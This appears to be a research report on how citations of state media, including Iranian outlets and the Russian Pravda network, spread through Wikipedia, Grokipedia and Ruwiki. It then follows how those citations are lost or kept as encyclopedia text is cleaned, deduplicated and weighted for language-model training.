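A state agency has little reason to misreport a football score or the cast of a film. The weapons list is more worrying, because governments have an interest in exaggerating what their missiles can do. The pandemic article probably contains both kinds of claim, such as the date schools closed and the official death toll. The newspaper cautions that a citation of an Iranian state outlet does not prove an influence operation and is not always disinformation.

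### Links per article and per citation

Whether 17,557 links is a lot depends on the size of the English edition. Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, used a copy from March 2022 with 6,476,790 pages. Dividing the links by the pages gives

17,557 ÷ 6,476,790 ≈ 0.0027,

or 2.7 links for every 1,000 articles. If the links were spread evenly, a reader would find one in every 369 articles.

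The table repeats this calculation for the three English counts, and also divides each by the 29.3 million citations in Yang and Colavizza's dataset.

| Count | Links in English | Per 100,000 articles | Per 100,000 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network (DFRLab) | 133 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Iranian outlets (The Jerusalem Post) | 17,557 | 271 | 60 |
| Iranian outlets (Rindsberg) | 29,000 | 448 | 99 |

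These rates are somewhat too high, because they divide link counts from 2025 and 2026 by citation totals from 2020 and 2022, and Wikipedia has grown since then. By The Jerusalem Post's count, links to Iranian state outlets made up well under a tenth of one percent of all citations on English Wikipedia and about 0.2 percent of its roughly 8.9 million citations of news media.

The links are unevenly spread, however. The weapons list cites an Iranian agency 156 times, while an article about a French village has no reason to cite one. The share of citations in articles on Iran that lead to state outlets would be more useful to someone reading about Iran, but none of these audits calculated it.

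The Jerusalem Post also doesn't give the denominator for one of its comparisons, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. It reports that Persian Wikipedia cites the 21 domains at 5.8 times the English rate. By raw count, Persian Wikipedia has 3.0 times as many links. If the rate means links per article, English Wikipedia would need about 1.9 times as many articles as Persian Wikipedia for both figures to be right. The actual ratio is much higher, so the per-article figure should be well above 5.8. The newspaper may have divided by something else, such as the number of citations.

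### The reference risk measure

A different approach is to measure what share of an article's references are bad by the editors' own standards. Baigutanova and her co-authors, who worked at the South Korean university KAIST, the Wikimedia Foundation and other institutions, call this reference risk:

RR = x / N

Here N is the number of citations in a version of an article, and x is the number of sentences that cite a deprecated or blacklisted source. Suppose the Tolmesk article has 20 citations and one sentence cites the Karvanian agency. The article's reference risk is 1/20, or 5 percent, if editors have deprecated the agency, and zero if they have given it a milder rating or none.

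Baigutanova and colleagues calculated the measure for English Wikipedia from 2010 to 2020, using the edit histories of 20,000 random articles and of the 10,000 most viewed ones. The average stayed below 1 percent. Among the random articles, it began to fall in 2018, the year editors created the perennial sources list. But it had been falling among the most viewed articles since 2016, so the list can't be the only cause of the decline.

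The researchers also counted how many articles cited at least one of the 54 domains that were deprecated or blacklisted in September 2021. The share fell from 0.95 percent before the list existed to 0.17 percent by March 2022, which is still about 11,000 articles. The odds that an article's reference risk had improved over the decade were 9.6 times higher for the most viewed articles than for random ones. The ten most viewed articles in each subject area cited no deprecated or blacklisted sources.

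This is good news about the sources that editors have banned, but it is weak evidence about state media as a whole. The 54 domains include sites that aren't state media, such as the music site Last.fm and the business database Crunchbase. Outlets with milder ratings, such as TASS and Xinhua, don't affect the measure. Neither does Fars, so an article could cite it 50 times and still have a reference risk of zero. Tasnim would have had no effect either, because editors deprecated it only in 2024. The researchers call their result a lower bound because the perennial sources list covers only a small fraction of potentially unreliable sources.

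*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) gives more recent figures, from a comparison of Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI. It covers only the English Wikipedia articles, as of 28 October 2025, whose titles also appeared on Grokipedia. These tended to be popular articles. Blacklisted sources made up 0.04 percent of their citations, and 0.6 percent of the articles cited at least one. Sources rated "generally unreliable", the class that includes TASS, made up 2.9 percent of citations and appeared in 21.8 percent of articles. Most sources in that class are not connected to any government, so these figures are only a very loose upper limit for the state outlets in it.

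In the same sample, Triedman and Mantzarlis found at most one citation each of globaltimes.cn and presstv.ir, the addresses of two state outlets that English editors deprecated in 2020. Either outlet may have had citations under another address. The Jerusalem Post found that the five most cited Iranian outlets in English were Mehr, ISNA, IRNA, Fars and Tasnim, and Press TV was not among them. Deprecation seems to work well, at least in popular articles. The larger citation counts come from outlets that editors have not deprecated, or have deprecated only recently.

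### Other languages and translation

Most editions of Wikipedia have no working equivalent of the English source ratings. *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and colleagues, 2023) found a perennial sources list in only 12 editions as of May 2023, and editors were still maintaining six of them. The Persian list had 14 sources and the Russian list had 60 domains, compared with 1,156 in English.

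The researchers applied the English list to the other editions and measured the proportion of articles that cited a deprecated or blacklisted source. Among the 40 largest editions, the proportion was unusually high in Russian, Armenian, Chinese, French and Bulgarian, and unusually low in English.

State media account for only part of this. The leading domain in the French edition was city-data.com, an American site, and the Daily Mail, cited in 181 editions, contributed a good deal across them. In Chinese, the main sources were the pro-government tabloid Huanqiu and the anti-government Epoch Times. In Russian and Armenian, most of the excess came from Lenta.ru. English Wikipedia blacklists only Lenta.ru articles published since March 2014, but a count by domain also includes earlier ones, so some of the Russian and Armenian citations may lead to articles that English editors would accept.

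Bad sources also tend to be cited on the same topics across languages more often than reliable ones. For each source, Baigutanova and colleagues compared the topics whose English articles cited it with the topics whose articles in another language did. They divided the number of topics in both sets by the number in at least one, a standard measure called Jaccard similarity. If 100 English articles and 50 Hebrew articles cite a source, and 30 topics are in both sets, the similarity is 30/120, or 0.25. On average, deprecated and blacklisted sources scored higher than generally reliable ones.

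The researchers conclude that weak sources may spread through translation from English to smaller editions, whose editors have less time to check them. Among the Uzbek articles that cited a deprecated or blacklisted source, 73 percent had started as translations, as had 58 percent of the Hebrew ones. In large editions such as Russian, Chinese and German, the share was below 5 percent.

That is plausible, but the figures don't include the share of all Uzbek articles that are translations. If that share is also around 73 percent, translated articles are no more likely than others to contain a bad source. An editor could also have added the source after the translation. Comparing the first version of each translated article with the original would show whether this happened.

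Translation is also unlikely to explain the high Russian and Chinese figures, since so few of the affected articles in those editions began as translations. Their editors mostly found Lenta.ru and Huanqiu themselves, presumably because these are well-known news sites in their languages. Translation matters more for small editions, where a careless import can go unnoticed for years.

### What the Wikimedia Foundation has said

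In September 2019 the website openDemocracy published a broader complaint about the Persian edition. Sina Zekavat, who wrote the article, claimed that Iranian intelligence might be using Wikipedia to exert influence and censor content. The foundation told Radio Zamaneh, a Persian-language news outlet, that it had reviewed the claims.

The Dutch research organisation SOMO and the campaign group Justice for Iran then did their own investigation. According to SOMO's *Wikipedia's challenges in Iran*, the foundation first dismissed their concerns but has since acknowledged shortcomings in its human rights due diligence. Their complaints were about who controls the Persian articles and came years before the recent link counts. DFRLab and The Jerusalem Post published their counts without a comment from the foundation.

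### What a link count leaves out

The Tolmesk article would add one link to a count whichever of these sentences it contained:

- "The army retook Tolmesk on 3 May without civilian casualties."
- "According to the Karvanian state agency, the army retook Tolmesk on 3 May without civilian casualties."
- "The Karvanian state agency reported that there were no civilian casualties, but hospital records list eleven dead."

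The first sentence presents a disputed claim as fact, the second attributes it, and the third corrects it. All three count equally in a link count, and so does a sentence about a football result. The count doesn't show whether anyone disputes the claim, whether the article names the outlet, or whether the claim is true. It also doesn't show whether the cited page contains the claim, a limitation Baigutanova and colleagues also acknowledge for reference risk.

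To estimate how many sentences state a contested claim without naming the outlet, someone would have to draw a random sample of the links, open each one and read the sentence it supports. Even a few hundred links would be enough for a usable estimate. EUvsDisinfo pointed out in 2022 that judging the damage would take a thorough analysis of each reference, but neither of the later link counts included one. Readers are unlikely to check the links themselves, since only about 0.3 percent of page visitors click on a citation, according to research that Baigutanova and colleagues cite.

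A count can also be too low because its list of outlets is incomplete. The audits of Russian material covered the Pravda network and four sanctioned outlets, but not TASS, the country's largest news agency. BestRef's *tass.ru*, a page from a website that ranks Wikipedia's sources, puts the agency's Russian site 21st among all sources in the Russian edition and 260th across languages. BestRef ranks its English site, tass.com, 1,163rd in the English edition. Ranks can't be converted into numbers of links, but a source ranked 21st probably has far more than the 922 links that DFRLab found to the whole Pravda network in the Russian edition.

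Counts based on reliability ratings also depend on whose ratings they use. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (2024) reports significant differences between English Wikipedia's perennial sources list and the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website. It also cites earlier work in which Wikipedia's language editions disagreed about whether some domains were reliable.

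## Other trusted pages that pass state media on

Anyone may copy and change Wikipedia's text, and two newer encyclopedias rely heavily on it. Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, uses the company's Grok model to write and edit its articles. Ruwiki is a Russian copy whose editors have changed it to comply with Russian law. English Wikipedia's source ratings don't apply on either site, so a claim from the Karvanian agency could remain there after Wikipedia's editors removed it. News sites and blogs also make state material seem more credible when they link to it.

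### Grokipedia

Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles, 99.8 percent of the total, in the three days after the launch. To compare them with the Wikipedia articles of the same titles, they split both versions into overlapping passages of 250 tokens, used a small language model to convert each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as the highest score. The 56 percent of Grokipedia articles with a notice saying they were adapted from Wikipedia scored 0.90 on average, and the others 0.77. Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, a Wikimedia business, but did the study independently.

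For the citations, the researchers looked up each web domain on English Wikipedia's perennial sources list.

| Rating on English Wikipedia | Share of Wikipedia's citations | Share of Grokipedia's citations |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |

Most citations on both sites lead to domains that the list doesn't rate. The researchers report that 5.5 percent of Grokipedia articles cite at least one blacklisted source, about nine times the Wikipedia figure. This comparison is a little unfair to Grokipedia, because its articles cite about twice as many sources and so have more chances to include a blacklisted one. Wikipedia still does better on the shares in the table, which don't have this problem.

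According to the study, Grokipedia cited the state outlets globaltimes.cn 2,903 times and presstv.ir 778 times, bringing back two deprecated sources that Wikipedia's editors had largely removed. Together they make up only about 1 in 10,000 of Grokipedia's roughly 40 million citations. But these counts come from a list of domains that Wikipedia hardly cites. TASS could not be on that list, however often Grokipedia cites it, because Wikipedia cites it too. The total for state outlets is therefore unknown.

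Grokipedia can also make it hard to tell where a claim came from. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that it contained 1,050 citations of conversations between Grok and users of the social network X. In one of them, a user asked for "dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, and Grokipedia cites Grok's reply in the opening section of its article about him. If Grok repeated a state agency's claim in such a conversation, the footnote would point to Grok instead of the agency.

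Some Grokipedia articles repeat Wikipedia's sentences word for word without the notice. The article on an Indian power station repeats a grammatical mistake from Wikipedia. If Grokipedia copied the Tolmesk sentence in this way, a reader who found it in both encyclopedias might think two sources agreed.

Chatbots with web search were citing Grokipedia within three months of its launch. In a January 2026 test by The Guardian, GPT-5.2, a model behind ChatGPT, cited Grokipedia nine times in just over a dozen answers, according to DigiBangla Tech's *ChatGPT Now References XAI's Grokipedia in Responses* (2026). heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that Grokipedia content also turned up in Claude's answers.

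Ahrefs, a company that tracks online search, has reported much larger counts. The trade outlet Storyboard18 reported early in 2026 that Ahrefs had found Grokipedia in more than 263,000 ChatGPT responses. Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (October 2026) gives Ahrefs's count across AI tools as 356,200 citations for Grokipedia and 24.9 million for Wikipedia, or about 1 to 70. The two Grokipedia figures may cover different tools, so they don't show how fast its use grew.

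How much weight a chatbot gives Grokipedia also matters. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn't the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk's Grokipedia* quotes Jim Yu, head of the analytics firm BrightEdge, as saying that ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews mostly use it for "non-sensitive queries" such as definitions. AI Overviews usually shows it beside several other sources, while ChatGPT often lists it among the first. These counts don't show how often the cited Grokipedia pages relied on a state outlet. At launch, at most 0.4 percent of Grokipedia's articles cited Global Times or Press TV.

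A bad citation in Grokipedia may be slow to disappear. Readers can suggest changes, but Grok decides on them. Grok also made more than three-quarters of the suggestions itself, according to an analysis by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, reported in Columbia Journalism Review. The legal publication Lawfare then found that the site had stopped reviewing edits in April 2026. Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt reported this finding in August under a headline saying that almost nobody had noticed. Alexandra Monakhova of the Russian business site RB.RU later reported that Grok had started checking articles again.

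The chatbot citations are evidence of live search. Training on Grokipedia is plausible, since its pages are public, but there is little evidence for it. In Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study*, the researchers say such encyclopedias are already being used to train future models, but they don't name any model. Their study of nearly 18,000 pairs of articles looked at political leaning, not state control.

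### Ruwiki and Runiversalis

Vladimir Medeyko, who used to run Wikimedia's Russian affiliate, launched Ruwiki in June 2023. It started with over 1.9 million articles from Russian Wikipedia, according to The Signpost (2025), the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteers, and only a limited group of approved editors maintains it. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024) reports that Ruwiki regularly removes criticism of the government, accounts of torture in prisons and references to people or groups that the state calls "foreign agents". Medeyko explained this to Novaya Gazeta Europe by saying that Ruwiki is a Russian organisation and Russia has its own laws.

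Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, measured what changed in Ruwiki's first few months. Ruwiki had kept the articles' edit histories, so the researchers could compare its latest version of each article with the last version it shared with Russian Wikipedia. Of 1,925,452 articles, 97.3 percent were exact copies and 0.9 percent were unavailable. Ruwiki's editors had changed the remaining 33,664, or 1.75 percent, but in almost half of those they had altered only things like tags, formatting or references, not the text.

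But the changed articles were much more popular than the rest, drawing 14.2 percent of all page views on Russian Wikipedia. Ruwiki had changed 77.5 percent of the articles connected with both Russia and Ukraine.

Some of the edits assert a Russian claim. Ruwiki changed the location of Zburevsky Kut, a lake in the Dnipro delta, from "Kherson region, Ukraine" to "Kherson region of Russia". Others remove information but leave the sentence true. Russian Wikipedia said that Vladimir Samokish was under international sanctions because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Ruwiki still mentions the sanctions but no longer gives the reason for them.

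The sources that Ruwiki's editors added most often were websites of the Russian government and of the administrations in occupied territory, and those they deleted most often included Ukrainian government sites. A list of outlets that includes only news agencies would miss many of these additions, because they come directly from the authorities.

To find the most common kinds of change, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini summarise each edit in up to 40 words. A clustering program then grouped the summaries, and the model named the groups and moved summaries that didn't fit. Nearly 44 percent of the edits reassigned territory, changed the wording about the war or altered information about sanctions. Many others were routine, such as age labels on articles about adult films and tags for Russian rules on medicines. The percentages are approximate because the same model summarised the edits,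 sorted them and checked the result. The data also stop in September 2023 and leave out any articles that Ruwiki's editors wrote from scratch.

Meduza's *A useless add-on* (2025) gives later examples. By then, Ruwiki's article on the war in Ukraine opened by calling it an indirect military confrontation between Russia and the US and NATO, and its article on the late opposition politician Alexei Navalny called his 2020 poisoning "supposed". But Ruwiki's chatbot would still recommend VPN services, which let users get around Russian website blocks, apparently because editors had not yet revised all the articles.

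That chatbot is the clearest link between Ruwiki and a language model. Since October 2024, Ruwiki's search page has used YandexGPT, a model from the Russian technology company Yandex, to answer questions using Ruwiki's articles and link to them. The chatbot retrieves the articles when it answers, which doesn't show that Yandex trained the model on them. The arrangement may reach a fair number of people, since the newspaper Kommersant (2026) put Ruwiki's audience at 13 million users in its introduction to an interview with Medeyko.

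In 2023, Medeyko announced a plan to use Ruwiki's data to train language models, according to Trokhymovych and colleagues. Outsiders can't easily check whether Yandex has done so. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper on another Russian model, notes a lack of transparency about how YandexGPT was trained. *RuWikiBench* (Grigor'ev and Chernyshev, 2025), from Moscow State University, uses Ruwiki to test how well models can reproduce encyclopedia articles, not to train them.

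A foreign developer collecting Russian web pages could include Ruwiki by accident. Nearly all of its text comes from Wikipedia, so a quality filter that selects for good encyclopedic writing would be unlikely to reject it. Trokhymovych and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Yang and Roberts that suggests this could matter. Models trained on an encyclopedia under national regulation linked political concepts with different adjectives than models trained on Wikipedia did. For Ruwiki itself, a link to model training is plausible but unproven.

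Runiversalis, an older Russian project launched in 2022, runs on the same software as Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Pro-Kremlin Wikipedia alternative off to a rough start* (2022) called it "a wiki in name only" because it had members-only pages, restrictive content rules and little transparency. Trokhymovych and colleagues suggest applying their method to Runiversalis but haven't done so. This report has no comparable measurement of its articles, and it is only plausible that they reach training data.

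### Websites that link to the Pravda network

A Pravda network article can also gain standing when an ordinary website links to it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, found 919 sites outside the network that linked to its articles between July 2024 and July 2025. For *Link by link* (2025), ISD analysts read one linking page from each of the 303 English-language sites and sorted the pages into four classes.

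| How the page used the link | Share of pages |
|---|---|
| Treated the article as credible, without disclosing its origin, bias or connection to an information operation | 81% |
| Mentioned the Russian origin but gave no further criticism | 11% |
| Had the link in a peripheral place, such as a comment section | 5% |
| Challenged the article and described it as part of a Russia-aligned operation | 3% |

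ISD's claim that over four-fifths of the citations treated the network as credible is based on the 81 percent figure, which counts citations that don't comment on the source as trusting it. A writer who linked to the network for an accurate quotation from a Russian minister, without commenting on the site, would presumably fall into the first class. This is a reasonable way to measure what readers learn about the source, but it doesn't show what the writer believed. ISD also doesn't say how often two analysts reading the same page agreed.

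Each site counted once, so the figure describes sites rather than links. More than three-quarters of the pages were on commentary sites, which ranged from established magazines to personal blogs. About 5 percent were on Russia-linked sites such as RT, which had no reason to warn readers. But ISD also found 34 sites with over a million visits a month that linked to the network as a reliable source, including The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes. Another 15 sites of that size, including The Washington Post and Newsweek, mentioned the Russian origin but not the operation. A Wikipedia editor who would never cite a Pravda site might well cite one of these.

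Pages that gave proper context averaged roughly 1,050 engagements on social media, compared with 90 for pages without it. ISD describes the pages with context as less popular because their total was lower, at about 9,500 engagements compared with more than 22,000, but there were only about 9 of them and 245 of the others. One widely shared fact-check could explain most of the difference in the averages, but the figures don't support the idea that readers ignore warnings.

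Some of the linking sites belonged to universities, such as George Mason University, according to ISD. A page on a university's website is not necessarily a scholarly paper, so these links are weak evidence about how often journals cite state media. Journal citations would also be hard to interpret, because a researcher who studies Russian propaganda has to cite RT to show what it published. A useful count would have to separate papers that analyse a state outlet from those that rely on it for facts.

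Pages from news sites and blogs are common in web crawls, so these links could well bring the network's claims into training data. ISD didn't trace any of the links into a training corpus. It also warns that search engines treat links as a sign of trust, so they may rank the network higher, but it didn't test this either.

### Community Notes on X

On X, users can add a Community Note to a post that they think is misleading. DFRLab and CheckFirst found 153 notes that referred to Pravda network sites between late 2023 and early 2025. Most of the links were warnings. About 110 notes gave evidence against a claim, about 70 called something fake or fabricated, and about 45 mentioned Russian propaganda. Some notes fall into more than one group.

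Around 25 of the notes dealt with one campaign in February 2025. Fake videos in the style of the American channel E! News claimed that Ukraine had secretly paid Ben Stiller, Angelina Jolie and other film stars. The note writers pointed out that the videos weren't on the channel's own accounts, that one video misspelled Jean-Claude Van Damme's name, and that Stiller had denied the story.

DFRLab says that other notes used the network to justify pro-Kremlin claims, but not how many. If about 110 offered counter-evidence, at most about 43 did this. The notes also covered only some of the posts promoting the network. CheckFirst collected 2,018 posts promoting its main site, news-pravda.com, in a limited sample from the first weeks of 2025.

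X publishes the notes as open data, so a developer could train a model on them, although DFRLab doesn't show that anyone has. If the developer removed the links before training, a note that reads "this video is fake" would keep its warning, because the warning is in the text.

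## What happens to a citation when an encyclopedia becomes training text

Wikipedia stores each article as wikitext, which is plain text with codes for links, headings and footnotes. In that form, the editor's sentence about Tolmesk looks like this:

```
The army retook Tolmesk on 3 May without civilian casualties.<ref>{{cite news |title=Tolmesk freed |agency=Karvanian State Agency |date=4 May}}</ref>
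```

Everything between the two "ref" tags is the footnote. On the page that readers see, Wikipedia's software puts a small number in square brackets after the sentence and prints the footnote in a list at the bottom. A developer who wants training text usually runs a program that deletes the tags and everything between them:

```
The army retook Tolmesk on 3 May without civilian casualties.
```

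The training software then splits the sentence into tokens, perhaps like this:

```
The / army / ret / ook / Tol / mesk / on / 3 / May / without / civilian / casualties / .
```

None of these tokens refers to the agency, so the model can't learn from this text where the claim came from.

The cleaning program deletes codes but keeps ordinary prose, so a source named in a sentence survives. In-text attribution is therefore the form of sourcing most likely to reach a model, but Wikipedia's editors ask for it only when articles cite certain outlets.

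### Datasets that drop references and datasets that keep them

Few developers clean Wikipedia from scratch, because several ready-made versions exist. Most of these leave the references out:

- Wikimedia's *wikipedia*, on the sharing site Hugging Face, has articles from November 2023 in more than 300 languages. Wikimedia describes the cleaning as removing formatting and "unwanted sections (references, etc.)".
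- Marin, an open project that trains language models, removes both reference sections and citations from its *wikipedia-markdown* dataset. Marin's *Dataset Card* gives the reduction of noise as the reason.
- Wikimedia Enterprise (2025) released a version on the data science site Kaggle in April 2025, without references.
- Penedo's *FineWiki* covers 325 languages as of August 2025. It excludes most sections with headings such as "References", "Notes" and "External links". The original wikitext, footnotes included, is in a separate field.
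- *wikimedia_filtered*, part of an open corpus called the Common Pile, has plain text converted from the English-language wikis of March 2025. It includes talk pages, so an editor's objection to the Karvanian agency could enter the corpus along with the article.

The main exception is a newer release described in Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face*. Since May 2026 it has included parsed references for 7.6 million English and 2.87 million French articles. It also scores each article for reference risk, the measure of bad sourcing that Baigutanova and colleagues used. Wikimedia Enterprise says most corpus creators discard this information. The company has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells access to similar data, but the other datasets support it.

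This release keeps the references, but as structured data separate from the prose, so a developer who uses only the paragraphs will still lose them. The agency's name will reach the model only if someone writes it back into the training text, preferably next to the claim.

DFRLab asked how Wikipedia's links to the Pravda network might affect models trained on the encyclopedia. Most of these datasets include an article's sentences but not its links, so the effect depends on what editors wrote and whether they named the source in the text.

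### Copies in web crawls

Wikipedia text also enters corpora through Common Crawl, because many websites copy its articles. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) searched several open corpora for such copies. They found them even in RefinedWeb, whose creators had excluded wikipedia.org so that developers could add a clean version of Wikipedia separately.

Two of the copies, both of the article "Qing dynasty", had the same passage about the Chinese economy, but its footnote numbers started at 147 in one and 148 in the other. An editor had probably added a reference higher up in the article between the dates of the two copies, which would have raised every later number by one.

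A footnote number can survive in text from a web crawl, but the number alone carries no information about the source. If the list of sources also survives, it comes at the end of the document, perhaps thousands of words after the claim. Models train on text in pieces of limited length, 8,192 tokens in one recent case, so the number and its entry in the list may end up in different pieces.

The leftover numbers can also help a sentence appear more than once. Developers use deduplication software to remove repeated documents, but two copies with different footnote numbers are not exact duplicates, and RefinedWeb kept both. In other corpora, Cheng and colleagues found two copies of the Natalie Portman article that differed only in spacing, and ten identical copies of the Adam Sandler article.

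Newer deduplication is more thorough. For its open language model *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI removed exact copies, then near-copies, then repeated passages of at least 500 bytes. This cut its web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. But the Tolmesk sentence is only 61 bytes long, so if fifty otherwise different pages quoted it, this process would leave all fifty in place.

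### How much weight Wikipedia gets

Developers can also repeat a source on purpose, which they call upsampling. A source's effective weight is

effective weight = share of the available tokens × number of passes,

where a pass is one run through the whole source. Dividing the result by the average number of passes for the whole collection gives the source's share of training.

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 lists 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia in a collection of 499 billion, or 0.6 percent. Wikipedia made up a larger share of the training because it was used 3.4 times, compared with an average of 0.6 times for the whole collection. Those 3.4 passes come to about 10 billion of the 300 billion tokens used in training, or 3.4 percent, close to the rounded 3 percent in the paper.

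The table compares GPT-3 with LLaMA, which Meta released in 2023, and with Olmo 3, whose developers published their full data mixture. LLaMA's share of available tokens is estimated from the passes and training shares that Meta published.

| Model | Wikipedia's share of available tokens | Passes | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 0.6% | 3.4 | 3% |
| LLaMA (2023) | about 2% | 2.45 | 4.5% |
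| Olmo 3 (2025), including Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.68 | 0.04% |

Wikipedia's share of training was about 70 times larger in GPT-3 than in the main stage of Olmo 3. The encyclopedia has grown much more slowly than the collections of web text used alongside it, and Olmo 3's developers didn't compensate by repeating its articles. They used 4.24 million of the 6.67 million documents in their Wikipedia and Wikibooks collection, so an article had roughly a one in three chance of being left out.

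A copy on another website could have received more weight than the original. The developers sorted web pages by estimated quality and repeated the best ones up to seven times. If a mirror of the Tolmesk article scored well enough, the model could have trained on it seven times even if the Wikipedia version was missing.

Wikipedia was used again in the next stage, midtraining, which used 100 billion tokens of selected text. Three billion of those tokens, or 3 percent, were questions and answers that another language model had written from Wikipedia passages. That is more tokens than Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied in the whole main stage. The timing may matter too, since *Olmo 3* cites earlier findings that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

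A source's weight matters because models recall frequent facts better. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared how often facts appeared in the training data of an earlier OLMo model with how well the model recalled them, and found that frequency strongly predicted recall, even early in training. The relationship may not always be smooth. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), which includes experiments on facts from Wikipedia, describes abrupt changes in learning as a source's share of the mixture changes.

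### Experiments that removed or added Wikipedia

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, on the Pile, an open corpus that combines 22 datasets. They also trained other versions, each with one type of source removed from the data, and tested all the versions on 27 sets of questions. The table shows how three of the removals changed the scores.

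| Source removed | Share of data removed | Change on Wikipedia questions | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 2% | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| Books | 7% | −3.5 | −2.7 |
| Common Crawl | 27% | −3.2 | −4.8 |

Removing Common Crawl hurt answers about Wikipedia's content more than removing Wikipedia did. But relative to the amount of text removed, Wikipedia's removal had about five times the effect. The smaller differences may be partly due to chance, because removing Wikipedia also raised the score on one group of difficult questions by 7.2 for no obvious reason.

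The researchers suggest that large, varied sources cover many of the same topics as specialised ones. The copies that Cheng and colleagues found are consistent with this. A developer who left out the Wikipedia dataset to avoid the Tolmesk sentence might still get that sentence from a web crawl.

Training models on more Wikipedia text has had mixed results. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) reports that a small Llama 3 model's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, fell from 34.7 to 31.3 percent after further training on 418 million tokens of Wikipedia. The paper concludes that the model had already memorised much of Wikipedia.

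A much larger experiment did improve recall. For *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025), researchers at Meta used a model to turn Wikipedia into a trillion tokens of new training text. They mixed this with a trillion tokens of ordinary text and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the mixture four times. Its score on SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, rose from 7.3 to 23.5, but it gained only 2.2 and 4.2 points on two sets of more ordinary questions. The extra ordinary text may explain part of the improvement. Still, the larger gain on obscure facts matters for claims that reach models through an encyclopedia, because the number of casualties in a border town is that kind of fact.

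Without such treatment, models miss much of what Wikipedia contains. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters recalled only about half of the Wikipedia subjects in its sample. A model of that size may therefore retain nothing usable from a single appearance of the Tolmesk sentence in its training corpus.

### Rewrites and translations

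While developing its Alice AI models, the Russian company Yandex compared training on rewritten encyclopedia pages with simply repeating the originals. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes training a model on different versions of pages that contained the answers to an internal test. With the original pages repeated, the model scored 59.5 percent. Adding questions and answers raised the score by 3.2 points, adding rewritten passages raised it by 4.6, and adding both raised it by 6.9. Using questions and answers without the original pages raised it by only 0.1.

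These were small experiments with pages chosen to match the test, and the benefits of several other rewriting methods faded at larger scale. Yandex kept the methods that worked best. At first, rewritten material made up about 5 to 10 percent of the tokens used to further train one large model.

When the developers later added a lot of other text, scores on factual questions sometimes fell. The developers thought this happened because each useful fact now made up a smaller share of the data. More passes through the data didn't solve the problem, so they rewrote about 30 percent of their wider collection of factual web pages. A sentence in such a collection can therefore appear in several forms that deduplication software won't recognise as copies.

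In-text attribution is less likely to survive rewriting by a model than ordinary cleaning. One of Yandex's examples starts with a plain statement that Peter I founded Saint Petersburg in 1703. In the rewritten version, a riverboat guide tells this to tourists. If a model rewrote the Tolmesk sentence in the same way, it would attribute the claim to an invented guide instead of the agency. Yandex's original sentence names no source, so the example doesn't show whether the model would have kept "According to the Karvanian state agency".

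The developers prioritized Russian-language online encyclopedias when choosing what to rewrite. They don't name the encyclopedias in their account of this step, so it is unclear from that account whether Yandex trained its models on Ruwiki, the altered copy of Russian Wikipedia.

Translation also adds copies of a claim to the training text. An English sentence and its Persian translation have almost no text in common, so software that looks for matching text will keep both. Penedo removes pages written mostly in English from non-English editions, since editors of small editions often copy English articles. This removes an untranslated copy of the Tolmesk article but keeps a translated one.

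### Corrections after the snapshot

A Wikipedia dataset is a snapshot of the articles as they stood on a particular date. Suppose an editor corrects the Tolmesk sentence in June, after finding hospital records that list eleven dead. A model trained on the May snapshot still gets the old sentence, even if the developer starts training a year later.

English Wikipedia is edited about every six seconds, but language models are often released long after their copy of it was made. For example, Olmo 3 came out in late 2025 with Wikipedia text from March 2023. Its developers also used web pages collected up to the end of 2024, which could include newer versions of some articles. Wikimedia Enterprise says a snapshot is usually good enough for pretraining, but recommends current data for systems that answer users' questions.

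Even a correction made before the snapshot may have little effect if older copies of the article outnumber corrected ones. Cheng and colleagues tested this by measuring how well different models predicted monthly versions, from 2016 to 2023, of about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles. They call the date of the version that a model predicts best the model's effective cutoff.

For models trained on the Pile, the effective cutoff matched the date of the Wikipedia snapshot, March 2020. The Pile's creators had upsampled that snapshot three times. A model trained on a deduplicated Pile, without those repeats, had an earlier effective cutoff.

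The result was different for RedPajama, a corpus with much more web text. It included a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2023, but the model trained on it best predicted versions of Wikipedia articles from mid-2019. More than 80 percent of the matching Wikipedia documents in the corpus predated 2023, and most of those were old copies in Common Crawl.

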